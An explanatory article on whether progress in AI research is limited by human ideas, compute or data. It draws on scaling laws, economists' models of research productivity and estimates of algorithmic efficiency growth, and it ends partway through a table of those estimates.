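# Diminishing returns in AI research: whether human design capacity, compute or data limits progress

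## What the bottleneck argument claims

Diminishing returns in AI research means that each further improvement to AI systems takes more effort than the last. In forecasts, this idea usually appears as a bottleneck argument, which holds that the people who design these systems are running out of improvements they can find, so progress will slow however much money is spent. Other researchers think the scarce inputs are compute (the processing power used to train and test models) and training data, rather than ideas. Which of these limits progress affects how long the fast progress of recent years can continue, and whether AI systems that do research could sustain it.

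### From an idea to a benchmark score

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or work through problems. Chinchilla, an older model, is a convenient example of how LLMs are made because its developer, the AI company DeepMind, published the steps.

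Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should split it between a bigger model and more training text. They measured model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The curves implied that the industry had been making its models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and beat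 Gopher on a wide range of other tests.

Developers still propose a change, test it in smaller experiments, use it in a large training run, and score the result on benchmarks, roughly in that order. The main addition since 2022 is that, after the text-prediction phase, models go through a long phase of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and learn from the grades.

The example includes both training compute and experimental compute. Training compute goes into the run that produces the released model, about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations for Chinchilla. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, as with the 400 smaller models. At a large developer, experiments can take far more compute than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research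 and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

Chinchilla was better than Gopher without using more training compute. Forecasters call this kind of gain an increase in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI warns in a February 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the name is slightly misleading because cleaner or better-chosen training data also raises efficiency. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute, and can expect a model about as capable as the old methods would have produced with six times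 the physical compute.

Models soon reach the top of individual benchmarks, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Another measure, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Cunningham and colleagues use both measures but consider both flawed.

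### Three claims that pass for one

"AI is running out of ideas" can mean that the current approach, the LLM, has few large improvements left. It can also mean that improvements exist but human researchers cannot find or manage them fast enough, or that adding compute to the current approach yields less and less. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the best-known sceptics do not hold all three.

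Yann LeCun is the clearest example of someone who thinks the approach itself is the problem. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that builds an alternative to LLMs. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He argues that a system trained on text cannot predict what its actions will do in the physical world. He wants "world models", which predict the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers LLMs a dead end, and on 16 September he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence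 humaine*, 2026, in French).

This claim is about the limit LLMs eventually reach, and it leaves open how much they improve before then. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun acknowledged that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which cites The Korea Herald. Programming and mathematics make up a good part of AI research, so LeCun could be right about human-like intelligence while LLMs keep getting better at the skills used to build new LLMs.

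Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gives weaker support to the claim that researchers are short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He explained that scaling up had worked so reliably that everybody began to do the same thing. Forecasters sometimes take his remark as evidence of a different cause, that the human mind has reached its limit. If he is right, the shortage can be eased by some people trying other approaches, which SSI exists to do. Sutskever also said he has views on what makes humans learn so much better than models, but he declined to share them.

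Two papers make the human-limits claim more firmly. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), which presents a system that invents network designs by itself, attributes each major leap in the field to a new architecture. It objects that earlier automated searches could explore only "human-defined spaces", which meant the designers' imagination limited what the searches could find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a finding from economics that ideas tend to become harder to find, and considers it likely to hold for AI research too. It adds that this may be only a minor friction if AI systems become useful researchers before progress stops.

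AI researchers disagree about which part of having ideas is hard. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics separated thinking up research from carrying it out, and often expected thinking it up to be harder for AI systems. Many said that AI systems lack creativity. Two participants said that producing many ideas is easy and the challenge is telling the good ones from the bad. Their answer blurs the line between the two sides of the debate, because excellent judgement reduces the number of experiments a researcher needs, and abundant compute for experiments can make up for poorer judgement. An apparent shortage of good ideas may therefore partly reflect limited capacity to test them.

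Sutskever was at first blunter about the diminishing returns from compute. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. Days later he qualified this, writing that scaling will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported on 28 November. His qualified position is closer to LeCun's doubts about the approach than to a claim that more compute no longer brings improvements.

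Both men have a financial stake in the answer. AMI Labs raised over $1 billion for world models, and SSI raised $3 billion on the premise that a new method can beat rivals with bigger budgets. That is no reason to dismiss their views, since people tend to found companies on what they believe. But their statements are expert judgements, and neither man offered measurements to support them.

### Less from compute, less from research

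A measurement does exist for the yield of compute, and it comes from the Chinchilla experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues scored their models by loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token; lower is better. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, they found:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The two fractions are the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text, but both shrink slowly because their exponents are small. Halving the fraction with N takes a model 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as large. Halving the fraction with D takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the whole reducible loss takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times the compute.

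With Chinchilla's own figures, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take 91 times the compute and lower the total loss to about 1.81. Halving it again would take another factor of 91, or more than 8,000 times the original compute in total.

The exact factor is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply a factor of about 49. A separate fit on a different collection of text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives about 51. Extrapolating any such formula far beyond its data is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla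 formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, and halving the reducible loss involves a gap of about 50 times or more.

Still, all three fits show steep diminishing returns across the whole range of the data. Diminishing returns to compute are therefore poor evidence of a recent slowdown, because the pattern already existed in 2022 and AI improved a great deal afterwards as developers multiplied their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew at that pace, a 91-fold increase would take a little under four years.

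Loss does not translate directly into usefulness. Ho of Epoch AI sketches capability, measured by the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, so every tenfold increase in compute raises the measure by the same amount. Sutskever's hundredfold increase would roughly halve the reducible loss under the Chinchilla formula, but whether that would "transform everything" depends on what a model can do at the lower loss, which the formula does not predict.

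Diminishing returns to research are a separate matter, measured with training compute held fixed. They occur when each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research effort, meaning researchers and experiments together, than the one before. Chinchilla shows why this might happen. Its 400 experiments revealed that the industry was splitting its compute badly, and correcting the split gave a better model for the same training compute. That correction can be made only once, so the next gain requires finding another mistake or a different method. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

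The two kinds of diminishing returns are easy to confuse because in both cases each further gain takes more resources. The Chinchilla formula doesn't measure how many good ideas remain. If anything, a low yield from compute is a reason to spend more on research, since effective compute is hardware multiplied by efficiency. If researchers can find a ninefold gain in efficiency, a 91-fold increase in effective compute needs only about ten times the hardware. The bottleneck argument is about whether researchers can find such gains and, if not, what stops them.

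### If the researchers doubled, or the computers did

The rival account holds that the cost of finding out which ideas work limits progress. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably not have helped one as small as GPT-2 (2019), so a test at that scale would have led researchers to discard one of the decade's most valuable ideas.

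Patel put this objection to Sutskever, asking how SSI, if it has 50 ideas, will know which one is the next transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) without the compute of its larger rivals. Sutskever replied that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present boom, ran on two graphics processors. He added that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He acknowledged that building the best possible system takes enormous compute, but said that proving an idea does not. However, he also agreed with Patel that the transformer won general acceptance because people validated it at larger and larger scales. His examples are also a biased sample, because they leave out the ideas that looked just as good on a few processors and then failed, which are the ones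 Paino was talking about.

Data may also be scarcer than ideas. Sutskever himself expects text-prediction training to run out of it, and participants in five of the interviews with AI researchers described the quality or quantity of data as a binding constraint. LeCun disagrees because he thinks the world is full of data and LLMs are the wrong kind of system to learn from it. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said in July 2026 that the public text on the internet, about 10^14 bytes, is roughly the amount of data that reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life.

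These positions imply different results when a developer adds researchers or compute. Suppose a developer doubles its researchers but not its experimental compute. If ideas are the scarce input, algorithmic efficiency should grow noticeably faster, though less than twice as fast, because some of the new researchers will duplicate others' work. If experiments are the scarce input, more proposals will wait for testing because each researcher has half as much compute, and progress will speed up only to the extent that the larger staff chooses better what to test. Suppose instead that the developer doubles its experimental compute and hires nobody. Those who think compute is scarce expect a clear acceleration, while those who think ideas are scarce expect the developer to test the same few proposals sooner and then have idle machines. LeCun would presumably expect little from either change while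 the work stays on LLMs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the human bottleneck its purest mathematical form. In this model AI systems can do a share α of research tasks, humans must do the rest, and the tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution σ below 1). With human labour L, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

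even with unlimited compute. Take σ = 0.5 as an example. When AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is four times what the humans could do alone; when it can do nine tenths, the ceiling is a hundred times. Doubling the researchers doubles the ceiling, and once research is at the ceiling more compute does nothing. The compute in this model runs AI workers and not experiments, so it cannot settle the quarrel over testing, but it shows how strong the human-limits claim becomes if some tasks remain closed to machines.

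Between the extremes, Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. One estimate they cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose, for illustration, that experimental compute made up the rest of research spending and that the shares stayed fixed. Doubling the researchers would then raise research effort by about 26%, and doubling the experimental compute would raise it by about 59%. Fixed shares are a strong assumption, though, because they amount to setting σ at 1, which rules out a shortage of one input limiting the gains from the other. The two sides disagree about whether that can happen.

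Ho's list of work still to be done includes a study of what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. The nearest substitute so far uses changes in the relative price of labour and compute to infer how well one replaces the other, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. OpenAI is thought to have used 90% of its research compute on experiments, but this could be either because experiments limit its progress or because its researchers cannot tell in advance which ideas are worth testing.

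## Why steady progress can need ever more research

Economists disputed whether ideas were running short long before AI researchers did, and AI forecasters have adopted one of their equations. The equation modifies a model of economic growth that Paul Romer published in 1990. In Romer's model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its number of researchers, so a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling the number doubles the rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet productivity was growing no faster. Jones kept Romer's idea that growth comes from research but allowed each improvement to be harder than the last.

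### The law of motion

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies Jones's equation to software. With R for research effort (researchers and experiments together), the equation is:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology. For Jones this was the productivity of a whole economy, and for AI it is algorithmic efficiency. The left side is the pace of progress, measured as the proportional increase in A per year. The constant θ converts units of effort into that pace.

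The duplication parameter λ measures how much the pace of research increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only 1.41, because the researchers partly repeat one another's work.

The difficulty parameter β describes how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. If β is 0, difficulty never rises, and if λ is also 1, the equation reduces to Romer's. A negative β means each discovery makes the next one easier. The parameter combines all the reasons for rising difficulty, including that researchers have used up the easy ideas or must learn more before they can contribute.

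Now suppose that A grows at a constant rate. The right side of the equation must then stay constant too, so the growth of R^λ has to offset the growth of A^β exactly. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Therefore:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.5, research effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. The constant θ does not affect this ratio, so a developer with more gifted researchers has higher efficiency at any given time, but in the long run its efficiency grows no faster unless its effort does.

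### Freezing research effort

In a simple case, λ and β both equal 1, so r equals 1. If research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. Then suppose the developer holds its effort constant, keeping all its researchers and machines but adding no more.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the absolute increase in A per year on the left and θ × R on the right. A given effort therefore adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year, however advanced the technology already is. Something that triples over a year of smooth growth has a growth rate of 1.10 per year at every moment, the natural logarithm of 3. So if efficiency is 1 on the day of the freeze, research is adding 1.10 a year on that day and continues to add the same amount each year afterwards.

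| Years after the freeze | Efficiency with effort frozen | Gain over the year | Efficiency if effort had kept tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 2.10 | ×2.10 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.20 | ×1.52 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ×1.34 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.39 | ×1.26 | 81 |

The researchers are as good as they were and add the same amount each year, but that amount is a smaller share of a larger total. So the first doubling after the freeze takes about 11 months, the next 22 and the one after that 44.

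Returns were diminishing before the freeze as well. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by research effort, fell by two-thirds every year, but effort tripled, so progress stayed steady. In the first year after the freeze, productivity falls by only about half, yet progress slows. Diminishing returns cause a slowdown only when effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them.

Progress also slows if effort keeps growing but at a lower rate. If effort went from tripling to doubling each year, efficiency would grow by factors of 2.58, 2.23 and 2.10 in successive years, with the yearly factor approaching 2. A one-time increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose the developer doubles its effort overnight and then lets it triple yearly as before. Efficiency grows faster for a while, but rising difficulty brings growth back to a tripling each year, with efficiency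 at twice the level it would otherwise have reached. The developer remains about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, sorts growth models by whether a larger population raises the long-run growth rate or only the level of income.

For whole economies, Jones concluded from the equation that long-run growth depends on population growth, since the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever. In the summaries on his website, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he writes that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than 50 years because education was rising, the economy was making better use of its workers, and a growing share of people did research. With John Fernald, he estimated in 2014 that such temporary sources may account for up to 75% of growth over the preceding half-century. The share of people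 doing research cannot rise above 100%, so he thinks growth could slow markedly. He also lists forces that could counter the slowdown, including talented people whom research has so far missed and AI that could assist or replace researchers.

AI research has expanded in much the same way, by taking a growing share of the world's talent, money and chips. The equation implies that forecasting AI progress requires forecasting research effort, but it doesn't show when this expansion has to end.

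### Eighteen times the researchers

The frozen developer is a made-up example. The best-known evidence that real technologies behave this way comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examined a range of industries, products and firms. The paper divides the growth rate of some output, such as chip density, crop yields or the productivity of the whole economy, by the effective number of researchers working on it. That number is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so it counts spending on laboratories and equipment as effort but doesn't go up just because salaries do.

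Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They gathered the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk that disputes their conclusion but accepts their data. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

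Few technologies have had such high returns to research as computer chips, although people often cite the 18-fold rise in research effort as a case of severe diminishing returns. That rise is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. By that arithmetic r was about 5, which means that each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density.

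The wider economy did much worse. According to the Asterisk essay, research effort in the United States has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. Epoch AI takes an r of about 0.32 for the US economy from the 2020 paper, and its own replication gave 0.25. Doubling productivity takes nearly nine times the research effort at 0.32 and 16 times at 0.25. Agriculture looks similar. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, which puts r at roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

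In *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, a summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, the same economists estimate that research productivity falls by 5.3% a year across the US economy, so research effort must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. For chips, they estimate that it falls by 6.8% a year. They also found that research productivity had declined at more than four-fifths of the companies they studied, and in medical research on heart disease and breast cancer.

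When output grows steadily, research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whatever r is. The 6.8% yearly decline for chips therefore mostly reflects how quickly the semiconductor industry expanded its research. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though r was about 16 times as high for chips. Forecasting what more research would achieve requires r, and the values for chips and for the whole economy are too far apart for either to serve as a default for AI.

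Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. In the frozen example, every researcher adds the same absolute amount each year, which one could fairly describe as ideas staying equally easy to find. For AI, though, there is good reason to use the percentage benchmark, because capability seems to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a fixed absolute gain in efficiency adds less and less capability.

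### Whether ideas are what became scarce

Productivity is an indirect measure of ideas. A better seed doesn't raise crop yields if farmers don't plant it, and the yield figures would look the same as if nobody had bred a better seed. The Asterisk essay's main objection is that researchers may be finding as many ideas as ever while markets have become worse at putting them to use.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of records on every US firm that patents. It finds that average patents per unit of research input are rising, and that a given percentage increase in research goes with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. But the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. The Asterisk essay, using a 2025 version of the paper, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research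 spending has risen 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the increase may not be real, but a steep fall looks unlikely.

To check whether patents had become more trivial, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. An algorithm that scores historical patents this way ranks the telephone and the elevator near the top. Breakthroughs per research dollar have tripled since 1977, but the average patent's stock market value has fallen. The essay concludes that firms are inventing better things but earning less from them, and suggests that better firms no longer win market share from worse ones. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that firms' own productivity kept growing at its former rate while less productive firms gained market share.

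A steady supply of patents is weaker evidence against Bloom and colleagues than it appears. In the frozen example, if each patent stood for a fixed addition to the technology, patents per researcher would stay constant while research productivity fell. Constant patenting therefore fits a β of 1. The tripling of breakthroughs is harder to explain this way. So is another finding by Fort and colleagues, that the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. That link should have weakened if each new patent added a smaller percentage than the last.

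Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, tested whether research still raises productivity in the firms that pay for it, rather than relying on patents. They used US census records on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual plants. They estimated the elasticity of productivity with respect to research spending, which is the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in spending. It was 0.010 up to 1991 and 0.019 from 2008 to 2018. They also calculated the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of accumulated research. On the common assumption that past research loses 15% of its value each year, this return rose from 8.8% to 23.5%. Other assumptions gave different returns, but they still rose.

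They infer that research results now go out of date faster. Firms should invest in research until the return falls to the cost, so something must have raised the cost of holding research as an asset. But interest rates had fallen, tax treatment had become more generous, and scientists' and engineers' wages had slipped relative to other people's. They also found no signs that adjusting research budgets had become more expensive or that employers had gained power to hold down researchers' pay, which left obsolescence as the remaining candidate. A separate estimate, based on how firms change their research when rivals spend more, also showed obsolescence rising sharply, although it uses the same data and depends on a particular model of rivalry.

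Faster obsolescence would explain how research can be profitable for each firm but add little to overall growth. VisiCalc, the personal-computer spreadsheet of 1979, had more than 18 rivals. It lost its lead soon after one of them, Lotus, found the winning design in 1983, so part of Lotus's gain came at VisiCalc's expense. In a later version of the paper, Ando and colleagues write that obsolescence affects growth by slowing the build-up of research capital and shortening the life of innovations.

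They also argue that managers would have noticed a collapse in research productivity and cut their budgets, whereas real research spending has grown. This argument is less persuasive. A 1% improvement is worth more to a firm with larger sales, so a growing firm can sensibly pay more for each percentage point, as the law of motion would predict.

The Asterisk essay and Ando and colleagues agree that research still works, but they give nearly opposite accounts of competition. The essay argues that good firms displace bad ones too rarely, while Ando and colleagues argue that innovations displace one another faster than before. Both could be true if a few leaders keep outdoing each other while the rest fall behind. The finding that research raises productivity about twice as much in market leaders as in other firms gives this some support. Still, neither account has replaced rising difficulty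 as an explanation for the economy as a whole.

Misallocation and commercial obsolescence matter much less for a single technology that engineers can measure directly. Algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute a training run needs to reach a given capability. That amount does not rise when hospitals and banks are slow to adopt a better model, or when Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI. They would matter again if someone measured AI progress by developers' revenue or by the productivity of the firms that use AI. Engineers may also have to discard refinements to one network design when they move to another, which is a technical kind of obsolescence. But a measurement of the best current models already includes that loss, and it is reasonable to treat it as part of what makes progress harder.

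Another objection concerns how economists count research effort. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) showed that research can increase without raising growth if it spreads over more kinds of product, each needing its own improvements. Studying one technology at a time, as Bloom and colleagues did with chips, removes much of this problem. They suggest a related problem, that companies now devote more research to defending market share, for example with "me too" drugs that barely improve on existing treatments. Both problems can arise in AI. A developer's researchers may work on video, voice, robotics or product features, and an analyst who counts them all as working on language model efficiency will overstate R and make the returns look worse than they are.

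### One history, several explanations

The objection that applies most fully to AI does not involve markets. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel for the same acceleration. Higher speed might itself make acceleration harder, but the car might also be climbing a hill, or its engine might be wearing out. The driver cannot tell which from fuel and speed records alone.

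The same problem arises in the equations. Bloom and colleagues observe research effort and productivity, but they don't directly observe the factors that link the two, which are the difficulty of ideas (β), the overlap between researchers (λ) and how much new ideas raise output. The economy-wide figure of 0.32 fits a β of about 3.1 with no duplication and ideas that feed fully into output. It fits equally well a β of 1 with a λ of 0.32, in which case most of the loss comes from researchers repeating one another. Or β and λ could both be 1, while a 1% improvement in ideas raises output by only 0.32%. Bloom and colleagues assign the whole decline to β by assumption, and they cannot tell from their data whether that is right.

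Measuring algorithmic efficiency directly rules out the last of these possibilities, because there is then no intermediate step between the ideas and the output. It still doesn't separate the effects of difficulty and duplication. As long as effort grows steadily, we can estimate only their ratio, r, from past data, so two developers with identical records can have very different prospects.

A developer whose effort and efficiency both triple each year could also have λ and β of 0.5 instead of 1. Since r is still 1, its record up to the freeze would be the same as before. After the freeze, its efficiency would grow by factors of 2.40, 1.83, 1.59 and 1.46 in successive years, rising about tenfold over the four years instead of 5.4-fold. This developer had been losing much of its added effort to overlap, so it loses less progress when it stops adding effort, and its problems also get harder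 more slowly. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs a period in which the growth rate of effort changed. There have been few such periods in AI, because the field has expanded almost without interruption.

An estimate of r is only as reliable as its measure of research effort. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Some of the progress credited to hiring more researchers may therefore come from faster hardware. Suppose efficiency rises fourfold while a developer doubles its researchers and multiplies its experimental compute by eight. An analyst who counts only researchers will estimate r at 2, while one who counts only compute will estimate it at 0.67.

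## How fast algorithms improve, and how much research it takes

Estimating r for AI requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and outsiders know the growth of research effort only roughly. Much of the disagreement about efficiency arises because forecasters infer it in different ways and count different things as progress.

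### Progress as a remainder

Forecasters usually infer algorithmic progress as the part of capability growth that training compute does not explain. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then:

capability gained per year = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Both growth rates count factors of ten per year, and k is the capability that a tenfold increase in compute buys when the methods stay the same. Rearranging gives:

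growth of algorithmic efficiency = (capability gained per year / k) − growth of training compute

The capability scale behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). On that scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In a breakdown cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, training compute contributes 0.27 units a year and better software 0.30, for a total of 0.57, slightly more than the trend. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 factors of ten, then k, the gain per tenfold increase in compute, is 0.27/0.65, or about 0.41 units. A gain of 0.57 units then takes about 24 times as much effective compute, and dividing 24 by 4.5 leaves a 5.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms.

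Any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. With the same 24-fold total, algorithmic progress would be eightfold a year if training compute had grown threefold a year, and fourfold if it had grown sixfold. The estimate is even more sensitive to k, the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute. If k is 20% higher than assumed, algorithmic progress drops from 5.3-fold to about threefold a year, and if k is 20% lower, it rises to about 12-fold. Forecasters also estimate k from the same compute figures, so one mistake can distort both k and the growth rate of compute.

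Such mistakes are likely because developers often keep their training compute secret. Outsiders know least about post-training, which is all the training after the text-prediction phase (pre-training).

Benchmarks also add errors to estimates of algorithmic progress. If developers tune their models to the tests, measured capability rises faster than real capability, and the whole excess counts as algorithmic progress. The estimates also depend on which test is used. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the training text. Karpathy used a modern collection of educational web pages, which Gundlach warns may resemble HellaSwag more closely than the original text did. If so, a different benchmark would show a smaller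 gain.

One of the two main ways to estimate a yearly rate from such data is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Because few models qualify at each level, a single pair can largely determine the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, each year.

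The other way is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates together. This uses more of the data but requires more assumptions. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that one of his papers treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, comparing developers overstates the effect of compute and understates that of algorithms. If smaller developers have the better methods, the comparison does the opposite. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated, which Ho calls potentially devastating.

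### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is close to threefold progress a year. Their original 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly factors of about 1.8 to 6.3. A recalculation with newer data left the central estimate unchanged but widened the range of yearly factors to between 1.5 and 64.

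Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same training methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. They combined this result with the historical growth of time horizons to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They do not treat the test as decisive, because the line flattens somewhat at the top and covers only two families.

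The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. For each capability level, the researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope gives 16-fold progress a year, while an average with subjective weights gives 60-fold.

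Gundlach's estimate, the lowest, comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight processors. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The organisers fix the data and the model's size, so entrants can improve only the network design and the training procedure. The organisers also document every record, and Gundlach had AI models estimate how many arithmetic operations each one took. Nearly all the time saved came from needing fewer operations rather than from using the hardware more efficiently. Since GPT-2 in 2019, efficiency at this size has risen about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

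| Source | Yearly factor | Period | Method | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2019–2026 | Records in a training competition | Training methods at fixed data and model size |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 (1.5–64) | 2012–2023 | Statistical model | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (2–40) | 2019–2025 | Time horizons compared with compute | Mostly pre-training |
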